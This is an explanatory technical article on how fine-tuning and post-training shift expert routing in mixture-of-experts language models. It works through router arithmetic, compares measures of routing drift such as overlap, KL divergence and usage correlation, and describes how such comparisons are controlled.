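# How fine-tuning and post-training change expert routing in mixture-of-experts language models

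## What do routers and experts do, and what does it mean to interpret an expert?

A mixture-of-experts language model uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token (a word or piece of a word). Most of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component, called the router, that picks a few experts for each token. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the idea to a 1991 proposal by Jacobs and colleagues, in which every expert usually processed every input. Later designs run only the selected experts to save computation. The largest model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) found that the ten highest-ranked models with disclosed architectures on the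 benchmarking site Artificial Analysis were all mixtures of experts.

Developers train a mixture-of-experts model in two broad phases. Pretraining, by far the longer, teaches it to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Further training then turns it into something people can use, such as a chat assistant. Researchers who want to understand or audit these models have begun to describe individual experts, but some of their descriptions come from models that have only been pretrained. Further training can change which experts process a token and what those experts do with it, so anyone who wants to rely on the descriptions needs to know how large these changes are.

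### One token through one layer

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, encodes each token and its context as a long list of numbers called the hidden state *h*. Each layer adds to *h* twice. First, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward network processes each token's hidden state separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with *E* of them and puts a router in front.

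The router is usually a single matrix *W* with one row per expert. It multiplies the hidden state to give the router logits, one raw score for each expert:

z = Wh

The layer selects the *k* experts with the highest logits. This set, *S*, is the token's route. A softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns logits into positive weights *g*, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts produce:

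y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h), summed over the experts i in S

The layer then adds *y* to *h* and passes the result upward.

Take a toy layer with four experts, *k* = 2, and a hidden state of just two numbers, h = (2, 1).

| Expert | Its row of W | Logit | Selected? | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | yes | 0.62 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | yes | 0.38 | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (0.2, 1) | 1.4 | no | none | not computed |
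| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 | no | none | not computed |

The output is 0.62 × (1, 0) + 0.38 × (0, 2) = (0.62, 0.76), and the new hidden state is (2.62, 1.76). Not running experts 3 and 4 on this token saves computation. Expert 3 missed selection by only 0.1, a gap called the routing margin. When the margin is small, a slight change in *h* or *W* can swap one expert for another, and expert 3's output need not resemble expert 2's.

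Models differ in how they compute the weights. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) trained OLMoE, an open model, and documented it in unusual detail. OLMoE applies the softmax to all the experts before selecting any. In the toy layer, this would give the same two experts weights of 0.46 and 0.28.

Because the router is linear, similar hidden states must get similar logits. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove a bound on this and check it on five pretrained models. Quite different hidden states can also get the same experts, because a router matrix with *E* rows responds to at most *E* directions in the hidden state. Anything outside those directions has no influence on selection in that layer, although the selected experts still process it. In practice the choice depends on even less of the hidden state. Ye and colleagues could predict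 the top-scoring expert 38 to 78% of the time from the 2% of hidden-state entries with the largest magnitudes, compared with 1 to 4% from random entries.

### Smaller experts, shared experts and balance

Current models tend to have many small experts per layer. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposed splitting each expert into several smaller ones and selecting proportionally more of them, with the same amount of computation. Going from 2 of 16 experts to 8 of 64 raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to about 4.4 billion. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts in every layer, and Kimi K2, a much larger model in Li's survey, selects 8 of 384.

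Dai and colleagues also added shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores, so that the other experts need not duplicate common knowledge. The benefit is disputed. Muennighoff and colleagues tried one shared expert, found it slightly worse, and left it out. DeepSeek-V4 keeps shared experts, but its first few layers route each token by a fixed hash of the token's identity, so further training cannot change which experts a given token goes to in those layers.

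Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so the rest learn little. In one of the OLMoE test runs, the first layer initially sent every token to a single expert. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty added to the training objective. For each expert, it multiplies the fraction of tokens the expert receives by the expert's average routing probability, then adds up the products, so the penalty grows as tokens concentrate on fewer experts.

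### How early the routes settle

Much of the routing pattern forms early in pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues ran the same sample of web text through saved checkpoints of OLMoE and counted how many of each token's eight experts matched those of the final pretraining checkpoint. After 1% of pretraining, about 20 billion tokens, up to about 60% of the experts matched, depending on the layer, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. After 40% of pretraining, about 80% matched. Later layers settled sooner, and the first layer lagged well behind the others.

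Routing also settles early in other model families. In *FLAME-MoE* (2025), most layers passed 70% agreement with their final routing by the middle of training, and the small models in *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) reached up to about 60% after 5% of training. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), routing hardened early, and slightly more so when training data was repeated. However, even at OLMoE's 80% agreement, one selection in five still differs from the final one.

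The neurons that matter inside an expert can also change while the expert's routing load stays much the same. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored each neuron in each expert by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, then compared the rankings at successive checkpoints. They picked out 240 cases in OLMoE's pretraining in which at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts while the neuron ranking changed appreciably (a rank correlation below 0.90). On fresh text, 209 of the 240 met both conditions again.

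### The stages after pretraining

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but is poor at following instructions. OLMoE's base model solved 3% of a standard set of school mathematics problems, and it solved 40.5% after the next stage of training.

Some developers first do continual pretraining, which is more next-token prediction on a large new corpus, such as text in another language or code. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) describes a run on about 31 billion tokens, of which half were educational web text, a quarter Python code and a quarter mathematics. The router's learning rate was twice that of the routed experts, and the shared expert was frozen for the first 3,000 steps. Choices like these determine which parts of the network can change, and they vary between developers.

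Post-training covers the stages that shape a model's behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. When the prompts are instructions, this is called instruction tuning. OLMoE's instruction-tuning set held about 608,000 examples, far less data than the 5 trillion tokens used in its pretraining. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. A common method is direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. OLMoE was trained with this method on 60,800 examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

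Large developers combine these steps in elaborate ways. DeepSeek-AI applied supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to a separate copy of the model for each domain, among them mathematics and coding, and then trained one final model to match the outputs of all the copies. (DeepSeek calls these copies "experts" too. They are whole models, each with its own routers and experts inside.)

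Of these training objectives, only the optional load-balancing loss explicitly involves experts. Unless developers freeze some components, each update adjusts attention, routers and experts together to improve the answers.

### Three kinds of claim about an expert

The claim that an expert "handles LaTeX", the markup language for scientific documents, could describe what text reaches the expert, what the expert computes, or what would go wrong without it. Each of these requires different evidence, and evidence for one only weakly supports the others.

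Claims about an expert's inputs are the easiest to check because this only requires counting. Muennighoff and colleagues counted how often each expert in layer 7 of OLMoE scored highest for each word or word piece in a sample of web text. Expert 3 scored highest for 91% of the occurrences of "brother" and 78% of the occurrences of "daughter". This expert can be described simply as receiving family words.

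Ye and colleagues argue that single experts respond to unrelated concepts and that it is better to study the sequence of experts across many layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon takes visibly different paths through the layers depending on whether it marks a type in Python code, introduces a list or separates hours from minutes.

Knowing which tokens a router sends to an expert doesn't show what the expert computes, and a selected expert's output could be close to zero. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, therefore measured the length of each expert's weighted output and projected that output onto the vocabulary to see which next tokens it made more likely. Expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE is active inside LaTeX formatting and strongly promotes closing brackets. The label "closes LaTeX brackets" thus describes what the expert does, not just which tokens the router sends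 it.

Herbst and colleagues had a language model write such labels for hundreds of experts, and a second model could usually use a label to tell an expert's own text from other experts' text. They conclude that experts are coherent specialists in small tasks, which seems to conflict with the view of Ye and colleagues. Part of the disagreement may come from sampling. The labelling model saw the 20 passages on which an expert's output was largest, and these could well be more alike than the passages the expert usually processes.

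The remaining kind of claim is causal. Researchers test it by removing the expert, or forcing it on for tokens that would not have selected it, and observing how the output changes. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), the model gave "brain" a 15.6% probability as the next word after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". Zeroing out expert 420 in layer 6 reduced that probability to 3.9%.

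Removing some experts harms a model far more than removing others. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 90% to 42%. Removing randomly chosen experts made no visible difference.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, found that an expert's usage frequency (the share of tokens it processes) did not reliably identify which expert's removal would hurt a model's prediction more. At each of 200 token positions per layer in three models, they removed the active expert with the highest usage frequency, then the one with the lowest, and compared the damage. They ran the same test on three other statistics that people use to rank experts. None of the four was reliable in any of the models.

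Redundancy explains much of this. Engmann and colleagues could remove seven of a token's eight experts in the early and middle OLMoE layers they tested and barely affect the average prediction, but removing two in the last layer did harm. Their samples were too small to rule out weak effects, and the result may not carry over to older designs with eight large experts, since all three models select from a large pool. Even so, how often an expert is used is poor evidence for a causal claim about it.

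### Why the released model may need its own description

These claims depend on different parts of the network, so further training can make one false while another stays true. The inputs an expert receives depend on *W* and on the hidden states from all the layers below. What it computes depends on those hidden states and its own weights. The effect of removing it depends on all of these, the other experts in its layer, and every layer above.

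The text a model processes also changes, from mostly documents for a base model to conversations and long stretches of its own reasoning for a released assistant. An expert's usage frequency can therefore shift even if no weights change, so studies of routing drift, the change in routing between two checkpoints, hold the text fixed. Wang and colleagues found prompts with different meanings that activated nearly the same experts while the model processed them, but different experts once it began generating a response. A description based only on prompt processing could miss most of what an expert does in an assistant.

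Early evidence is mixed on whether descriptions of experts carry over from a base model to its post-trained version. Su and colleagues found the same three critical experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and its base model, and they also found no change in two other model families. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the post-training change in neuron importance happens during supervised fine-tuning. The rank correlation between neuron importance before and after that stage was 0.97 in OLMoE but 0.85 in Instella, another open model, and later stages changed little in either. A description of the base model would therefore probably be more reliable after post-training for OLMoE than for Instella.

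Researchers also do not always study the same checkpoint. The family-words expert is in OLMoE's base model, while Zhou and colleagues mapped domain-specific neurons in an instruction-tuned version of a later release. Both models are called OLMoE, but a reader who combined the two findings would be assuming that expert 3 has the same role in both.

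## How is a change in routing measured?

To measure a change in routing, a researcher can run the same text through a base model and its post-trained version, recording each token's route and router logits at every layer. Several measures can reduce these records to a single number. Some compare routes token by token, some compare only each expert's total usage, and some compare the router logits. These measures sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about whether routing has changed.

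### Comparing routes token by token

The most direct measure is per-token overlap, the share of a token's experts that stay the same. Let Sₜ be token *t*'s route in the earlier checkpoint and S′ₜ its route in the later one. Over *N* tokens,

overlap = (1/N) Σₜ |Sₜ ∩ S′ₜ| / k

A token that keeps six of its eight experts between two checkpoints has an overlap of 75%. Muennighoff and colleagues call this measure router saturation when the later checkpoint is the end of pretraining, and the OLMoE percentages in the previous section are router saturation figures. *Continual Pre-training of MoEs* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) extended the measure to compare a model before and after a further stage of training.

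Unrelated routes overlap a little by chance. If a router picked *k* of *E* experts at random, it would pick each expert with probability k/E, so two random routes would share a fraction k/E of their experts on average. This gives the 12.5% chance level already mentioned for OLMoE, and 6.25% for 8 of 128 experts. In *Router Prior Bias*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) shuffled expert identities in a record of the experts that a base model favoured. On two datasets, 9.4% and 10.4% of the top six experts still matched, close to the 9.4% expected by chance for 6 of 64 experts.

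The baseline is higher when some experts receive more tokens than others. If both checkpoints chose at random among the same 64 of 128 experts, they would agree on 12.5% of selections rather than 6.25%. An overlap slightly above k/E can therefore arise simply because the same experts remain popular.

Overlap ignores the order of the experts within a route and the weights on their outputs. As Muennighoff and colleagues point out, the weights can still change when overlap is 100%. In *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a training method that varied the number of active experts between 6 and 10 changed the top-scoring expert for 13.6% of tokens. Only 7.1% of the top eight differed, so much of the change was in the order of experts within the route.

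Some studies instead use Jaccard drift, which is the fraction of experts appearing in either of two routes that appear in only one of them. A single swap gives a drift of 2/(*k* + 1), or 0.22 when *k* is 8 and 0.29 when *k* is 6, so drift values aren't comparable between models with different *k*. This problem appears in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measured how routes change under quantization, where a model's weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. With 4-bit weights, DeepSeek-V2-Lite (six experts per token) had a higher Jaccard drift than OLMoE (eight per token), 0.130 against 0.114, but swapped fewer experts per token, 0.47 against 0.53.

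The number of swaps, which counts how many experts changed, has been recommended for comparing models. However, plain overlap agrees with Jaccard here, since DeepSeek-V2-Lite kept 92.2% of its selections and OLMoE kept 93.4%. Overlap measures the share of selections that stayed the same, which seems more useful than the number of swaps for judging whether a description of an expert's inputs still holds.

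All these measures also assume that expert 5 in one checkpoint corresponds to expert 5 in the other. That is reasonable when one checkpoint was trained from the other, but not for two models trained separately, where the numbering is arbitrary.

### Comparing how much each expert is used

In symbols, the usage frequency of expert *e* is

fₑ = (number of tokens with e in Sₜ) / N

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, used these frequencies to compare a base model with its chat version. For each instruction, they listed the usage frequency of every expert in every layer, computed the Pearson correlation between the two models' lists, and averaged the result over instructions. With f̄ as the mean frequency, the correlation is

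r = Σₑ (fₑ − f̄)(f′ₑ − f̄′) / √[Σₑ (fₑ − f̄)² × Σₑ (f′ₑ − f̄′)²]

A high correlation between expert loads before and after fine-tuning means that the experts that received the most tokens generally still do, but individual tokens may have moved to different experts. For example, a layer with four experts and one expert per token might send 50 tokens of type A to expert 1 and 50 tokens of type B to expert 2. If the two groups swap experts after fine-tuning, every token has moved but each expert's load is unchanged.

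| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Type A tokens (50) | expert 1 | expert 2 |
| Type B tokens (50) | expert 2 | expert 1 |
| Usage frequencies of experts 1 to 4 | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% |

The usage frequencies are unchanged and their correlation is 1, but every token now goes to a different expert. A description such as "expert 1 receives type A tokens" is now false, and no measure based on usage frequencies would detect this.

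Correlation can also miss changes in the frequencies themselves, because it ignores their scale. Suppose four experts handle 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of tokens before fine-tuning, and 28%, 26%, 24% and 22% after it. The correlation is exactly 1, even though the load is now nearly even. Total variation distance captures this change. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in each expert's share of all selections, which equals the fraction of the load that has moved between experts. In this example it is 16%.

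Total variation distance would still be zero for the swapped tokens, and real models show a milder version of the same disagreement. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Moonlight-16B-A3B, which selects 6 of 64 experts, on code, once with a load-balancing loss and once without. The total variation distance from the base model was almost the same in the two cases, 0.317 and 0.315, but per-token overlap with the base model was 39% with the loss and 48% without it. Comparing only expert usage would have missed this difference in how far routing moved.

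Thérien and colleagues also track maximum routing imbalance, the usage frequency of the busiest expert in a layer:

imbalance = maxₑ fₑ

They devised this measure as a stand-in for speed, because when experts sit on different chips, the chip with the busiest expert can hold up all the others. In their models that select 3 of 31 experts, perfect balance would give 9.7%. It is useful for engineers but is a poor measure of drift, because it stays the same if one expert's load passes to another. In the swap above, it is 50% both before and after.

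### Comparing router scores

KL divergence compares the router's probabilities for all the experts, whether or not it selects them. If *p* is the softmax of the router logits in the earlier checkpoint and *p′* is the softmax in the later one, then for each token

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σₑ pₑ ln(pₑ / p′ₑ)

The result is zero when the two distributions match and large when the later router gives little probability to experts that the earlier router strongly favoured. The unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used.

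Because KL is continuous, it picks up gradual changes that leave every route intact. For the same reason, it can be tiny when a route changes completely. In a layer that uses one expert per token:

| Change | Logits before | Logits after | Selected expert | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A near-tie flips | (2.0, 1.9, 0, 0) | (1.9, 2.0, 0, 0) | changes | 0.004 nats |
| The router becomes less confident | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | stays the same | 0.18 nats |

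When experts 1 and 2 are nearly tied and swap probabilities of 0.46 and 0.42, the distribution barely changes, but the token goes to a different expert. When the probability of expert 1 falls from 0.95 to 0.71, the KL divergence is about 40 times larger, but the token still goes to expert 1.

The effect of this loss of confidence depends on the architecture. In a layer that applies the softmax to all experts before selecting, as in OLMoE, the contribution of expert 1 would shrink by a quarter. In a layer that rescales the selected weights to add up to one, the output wouldn't change, since the only selected expert always has a weight of one.

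KL also depends on which distribution comes first. In the lower row of the table, reversing the order gives 0.29 nats instead of 0.18. In *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) put the safety-trained model first and its fine-tuned version second. They measure KL only at the last token of each harmful instruction. The response starts from there, so it is a sensible place to look for a change in whether the model refuses, but the measurement doesn't describe routing at other tokens.

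Some routers add a bias to each expert's score when they select experts, but leave it out when they compute the weights for the experts' outputs. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains such biases during fine-tuning. For these routers, a KL divergence computed from the unbiased logits would miss any rerouting that the biases cause.

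### Comparing an expert's words and partners

Vocabulary specialization asks how consistently a particular word or word piece goes to a particular expert:

specialization(e, x) = (occurrences of x that go to expert e) / (all occurrences of x)

The 91% figure for "brother" in OLMoE was a specialization score of this kind. To turn it into a measure of change, Thérien and colleagues assign each vocabulary entry to the expert that processes it most often in the earlier checkpoint. They keep that assignment fixed and recompute the scores with the later checkpoint's routes. If Vₑ is the set of entries assigned to expert *e*, the layer's score is

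(1/E) Σₑ (1/|Vₑ|) Σ specialization′(e, x), with the inner sum over the entries x in Vₑ

The layer score averages over the words assigned to each expert, and then over experts. If "brother" went to its main expert, expert 3, in 90% of its occurrences before training and 60% afterwards, its contribution falls from 0.9 to 0.6. A lower layer score means that the router sends words to their old main experts less often.

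This is close to what someone would want to know about the family-words expert. However, the score doesn't show which experts now receive the words it lost, and a rare word counts as much as a common one assigned to the same expert. The score also ignores context. Thérien and colleagues note that "for" may have a very different hidden state in English prose and in code, so the score depends on the text used to compute it. If an expert that received colons only from Python type annotations lost all of them and gained an equal number from lists, its score for the colon would stay the same.

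The names of these measures are not standard. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) uses "vocabulary specialization" to mean the entropy (spread) of the tokens an expert receives, so a lower value means more specialization. It uses "router saturation" to mean the entropy of the router's probabilities, which doesn't involve comparing checkpoints.

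Co-activation describes which experts work together. If Nᵢ counts the tokens that use expert *i*, and Nᵢⱼ counts those that use both *i* and *j*, then

Cᵢⱼ = Nᵢⱼ / Nᵢ

Co-activation, Cᵢⱼ, is the share of expert i's tokens that expert j also processes, so its value depends on the order of the pair. If expert 1 processes 100 tokens, expert 2 processes 60, and they share 30, then C₁₂ is 0.3 and C₂₁ is 0.5. Thérien and colleagues compute this for every pair in both checkpoints and take the median of the absolute differences |Cᵢⱼ − C′ᵢⱼ|. A large change confined to a few pairs may barely affect this median. The measure also requires at least two experts per token, and like usage frequency it doesn't track individual tokens. If type A tokens used experts 1 and 2, type B tokens used experts 3 and 4, and the two groups then swapped experts, co-activation wouldn't change.

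Lee and colleagues compare larger groups of experts. They link experts that often appear in the same route, keep the strongest 10% of links, and run an algorithm that divides the experts into communities. They then score how well the base model's communities match the fine-tuned model's, using normalized mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret. For one fine-tuned version of Moonlight, the match was 0.73 with 5% of the links kept and 0.41 with 20%, although the ranking of the training methods stayed the same. The real networks also scored only 0.04 to 0.09 higher than random networks that preserved how often each expert was used but not which experts appeared together. Most of the match therefore seems to come from how often each expert is used rather than from the same experts consistently appearing together.

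### Drift and its effects

None of these measures shows whether a change in routing affects what the model writes. Sakthivel and colleagues tested this for quantization. They recorded the routes of a 4-bit version of OLMoE, then forced the full-precision model to follow them. If the altered routes were responsible for the 4-bit model's worse predictions, the full-precision model's loss should have risen nearly as much as the 4-bit model's. It rose only 2.7% as much. As a check, they forced the full-precision model to follow its own recorded routes, and its loss didn't change.

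Across 16 quantization settings, routing drift and the increase in loss had a correlation of 0.91. The forced-routing test showed that the damage came mostly from imprecise weights rather than routing, which the correlation alone could not have shown. But the swaps were mainly between the experts ranked eighth and ninth, whose scores were close. Fine-tuning might replace higher-ranked experts, and the test covered only one model, so it doesn't show that routing drift is generally harmless.

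A model can also change a great deal with little routing drift. He et al. compared fine-tuning methods by router KL and by how much the layers' outputs changed. Their own method had the lowest router KL and the largest change in outputs.

### What a sound comparison holds constant

A study should feed both checkpoints the same text, preferably text that neither saw in training. Thérien and colleagues used 20 million held-out tokens from each of three sources (English web text, German web text and code) and reported the results separately. Lee and colleagues used about 5,000 tokens per domain. They switched off the temporary router adjustments used in training so that they measured only what the router had learned.

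Both checkpoints also need to receive the prompt in the same format. A chat model normally receives a prompt inside a chat template, which adds markers showing who is speaking, while a base model usually receives plain text. If each checkpoint gets its usual format, the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the template, because attention carries information from the markers into the tokens that follow.

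Text or other input placed before a prompt can change routing even when the weights are frozen. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) examines models adapted through their prompts alone. On gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, rewriting the prompt gave a score of 0.03–0.07 on the paper's measure of routing displacement. Adding a prefix of learned vectors gave 0.10–0.15 in early layers and 0.23–0.28 in late ones. A chat template is a much weaker intervention than a learned prefix, so its effect may be small, but a study that changes the template and the weights together can't separate their effects. Since most base models have seen few templates and chat models rarely receive plain text, the safest approach is to run both checkpoints in both formats.

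Some routing differences come from rounding errors rather than training, since a rounding error can change the route when the routing margin is small enough. Sakthivel and colleagues found that repeated runs at the same precision gave identical results, so their noise floor was zero. However, loading the same OLMoE weights at 8-bit precision changed an average of 0.22 of each token's eight experts, and 4-bit precision changed 0.53. Comparing a full-precision base model with a 4-bit chat model would therefore mix these changes with those caused by post-training. To avoid this, both checkpoints should run at the same precision, on the same software, and with the same batch size. Running one checkpoint twice under the study's conditions gives the noise floor for that set-up.

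Tokens in the same prompt share a context, and their routes tend to change together, so 10,000 tokens from 100 prompts carry less information than 10,000 independent observations. Sakthivel and colleagues therefore calculated their error margins by resampling whole prompts. Averaging over layers can also hide a large change in one layer. If every route changed in one of OLMoE's 16 layers and none changed in the rest, average overlap would still be about 94%.

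Results should be reported separately for prompts and responses, because even a single model uses experts differently for each. Lee and colleagues compared expert usage for mathematics and code in the base version of Moonlight, on a similarity scale where 1 means the same pattern. The similarity was 0.44 for prompts and 0.79 for responses. If post-training makes responses longer, an average over both will shift towards the experts used for responses, even if the router treats every token as before.

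For a response that each model writes itself, the tokens differ, so per-token overlap no longer applies. Usage frequencies still do, but they mix a change in routing with a change in text. Running the post-trained model's response through the base model as well separates the two. Write f(text) for an expert's usage frequency in the base model, f′ for its frequency in the post-trained model, and text′ for the post-trained model's response. Then

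f′(text′) − f(text) = [f′(text′) − f(text′)] + [f(text′) − f(text)]

Comparing the two models on the same response measures routing drift, and comparing the base model's routing on the two responses measures the effect of the different text. Suppose an expert handles 10% of tokens when the base model writes its own response, 16% when the base model reads the post-trained model's response, and 18% when the post-trained model writes that response. Six of the eight percentage points then come from the text and two from drift. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* takes the most probable token at each step so that random sampling doesn't add a further difference.

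## Why does fine-tuning move routing, even when the router is frozen?

A token's router logits are z = Wh, where *W* is the router matrix and *h* is the hidden state that reaches the router. When two checkpoints process the same text, these logits can differ only if training changed *W* or *h*. Freezing the router keeps *W* fixed, but the rest of the network keeps learning, so *h* changes and the same router can select different experts.

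### Splitting the change in the logits

Write ΔW for the change in the router and Δh for the change in a token's hidden state. The new logits are

z′ = (W + ΔW)(h + Δh) = Wh + ΔW h + W Δh + ΔW Δh

Subtracting the old logits, Wh, gives

Δz = ΔW h + W Δh + ΔW Δh

The term ΔW h is the effect of changing the router while keeping the old hidden state, and W Δh is the effect of changing the hidden state while keeping the old router. The term ΔW Δh appears only when both have changed, and it is small when both changes are small. Freezing the router sets ΔW to zero, which removes ΔW h and ΔW Δh but leaves W Δh.

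The toy layer described earlier gave h = (2, 1) the logits 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.5, and selected experts 1 and 2. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the router weights *W* unchanged but moves the hidden state to (2, 1.3). The logits become 2.0, 1.65, 1.7 and −1.35, so expert 3 replaces expert 2.

Δh includes the effects of changes to the token embeddings, all the layers below, the attention step in the same layer, and the normalization that rescales the hidden state just before routing. Even the lowest router can therefore receive different inputs after fine-tuning. In models that add a bias to each expert's score, developers must also freeze the biases, or expert selection can change even if *W* and *h* stay the same.

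Some changes in the hidden state have no effect on routing. *RARE* (2026), a method for steering a model by adding vectors to its hidden states, removes the part of each vector that affects routing. The rest can change the model's behaviour without changing the routes. A change that raises all the router's logits equally also leaves routing unchanged, because their ranking and softmax stay the same. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't remove the part that affects routing, so Δh will usually change some logits more than others.

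### How small a shift changes a route

Whether a shift changes the route depends on the routing margin. Take a layer with four experts that selects two:

| Expert | Logit before | Shift | Logit after | Selected before | Selected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 2.0 | −0.06 | 1.94 | yes | no |
| 3 | 1.9 | +0.06 | 1.96 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | no | no |

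The margin between experts 2 and 3 is 0.1, so lowering expert 2's logit by 0.06 and raising expert 3's by 0.06 is enough to reverse their order. If every logit had moved by less than 0.05, half the margin, the route could not have changed, because expert 2 would have stayed above 1.95 and expert 3 below it. *ReMoE* (2026) proves the same rule for routing probabilities. Larger shifts don't always change the route. For example, adding 0.5 to all four logits leaves it the same.

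The swap changes the layer's output a lot even though the logits barely moved. If the layer rescales the selected weights to add up to one, expert 2 had a weight of 0.27 before the swap and expert 3 has 0.26 after it, so about a quarter of the mixture now comes from a different expert.

The same error in the hidden state can thus reroute one token but not another, as *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out. Predicting routing drift requires knowing both the average size of Δh and how many tokens are close to the boundary.

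Differences in how software carries out arithmetic can change which experts a model selects, even without any learning. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran the same 24-layer model on two software engines, one built for training and the other for generating text. The engines selected different experts in an average of 3.69 layers per position, and they agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions.

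The lowest-ranked experts selected for a token are the most easily replaced. Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 directions in the hidden states and checked which experts the tenth layer selected for 50,000 tokens of mathematical text. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

### One changed route leads to others

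When one expert replaces another for a token, the layer adds a different vector to that token's hidden state. The next layer's attention uses this hidden state for that token and for later tokens that attend to it, so the next router receives a different input even if fine-tuning did not change the weights in between.

The toy layer shows how a small change can grow. Originally, the hidden state leaving the layer was (2.62, 1.76). After the input shifts to (2, 1.3), experts 1 and 3 run instead, with weights of 0.57 and 0.43. If expert 1 still produces (1, 0) and expert 3 produces (−1, 0), the hidden state leaving the layer is (2.15, 1.3). A change of 0.3 in one entry of the input has changed both entries of the output by nearly 0.5. With a different expert 3, the change could have shrunk instead.

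*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) altered expert assignments at chosen points in a Qwen and a Gemma model to see whether expert selection changed downstream. At least one downstream set of experts changed in 91.5% of the joint interventions on Qwen and 83.5% of those on Gemma. A single changed set is enough to count, so the figures show that knock-on changes are common but not how large they are. The paper warns against reading the figures as a measure of effect.

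*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) provides further evidence from a variant architecture called NESTOR, whose routers first send each token to several "columns", each with its own attention and experts. The researchers gave tokens the column routes of other, randomly chosen tokens and measured how much next-token prediction worsened. Doing this in one of the model's seven blocks at a time raised the loss by amounts that add up to 0.31 nats, while doing it in all seven at once raised it by 0.40. In a second training run, the figures were 0.34 and 0.48. Chu and colleagues conclude that later routers depend on features computed under the normal routing of earlier blocks. That is plausible, but the damage could also compound in the attention and expert computations even if the routers played no part.

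### A limit on how far the logits can move

Proposition 1 of Wang and colleagues is the bound mentioned earlier, which keeps the logits of similar hidden states close together. To state it exactly, collect the hidden states of many tokens, find the *r* directions in which they are strongest, and let Π be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying in those directions. Then for any two tokens *i* and *j*,

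‖Whᵢ − Whⱼ‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ × ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' logits. On the right, ‖WΠ‖ is the most the router can stretch a vector in the main directions, and it multiplies the distance between the hidden states in those directions. The last term accounts for the part of the difference outside those directions. The proof splits hᵢ − hⱼ into these two parts, applies *W* to each, and uses the triangle inequality.

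The researchers checked five models by comparing all pairs of tokens in 16 web-text sequences at the middle layer, and the pattern held in all five. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with *r* set to 1,200, the part of the difference outside the main directions was negligible, and the actual distances between logits were far below the bound.

Wang and colleagues conclude that similar hidden states must activate similar experts. This tends to hold, but the bound is on logits, and the margin example shows that two tokens with almost the same logits can still receive different experts.

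Their experiments compare tokens within one model. Applying the result to fine-tuning is an inference, but a short one, because the proof works for any two vectors. Let one be a token's hidden state before fine-tuning and the other its hidden state afterwards. With a frozen router,

‖W Δh‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ × ‖Π Δh‖ + ‖W(I − Π) Δh‖

If the right-hand side is below half the token's routing margin, no logit can move far enough to change the route. Fine-tuning that barely changes the hidden states should therefore leave most routes alone, and the routes that do change should mostly belong to tokens with small margins. If the router is also trainable, the bound needs an extra term, ‖ΔW(h + Δh)‖.

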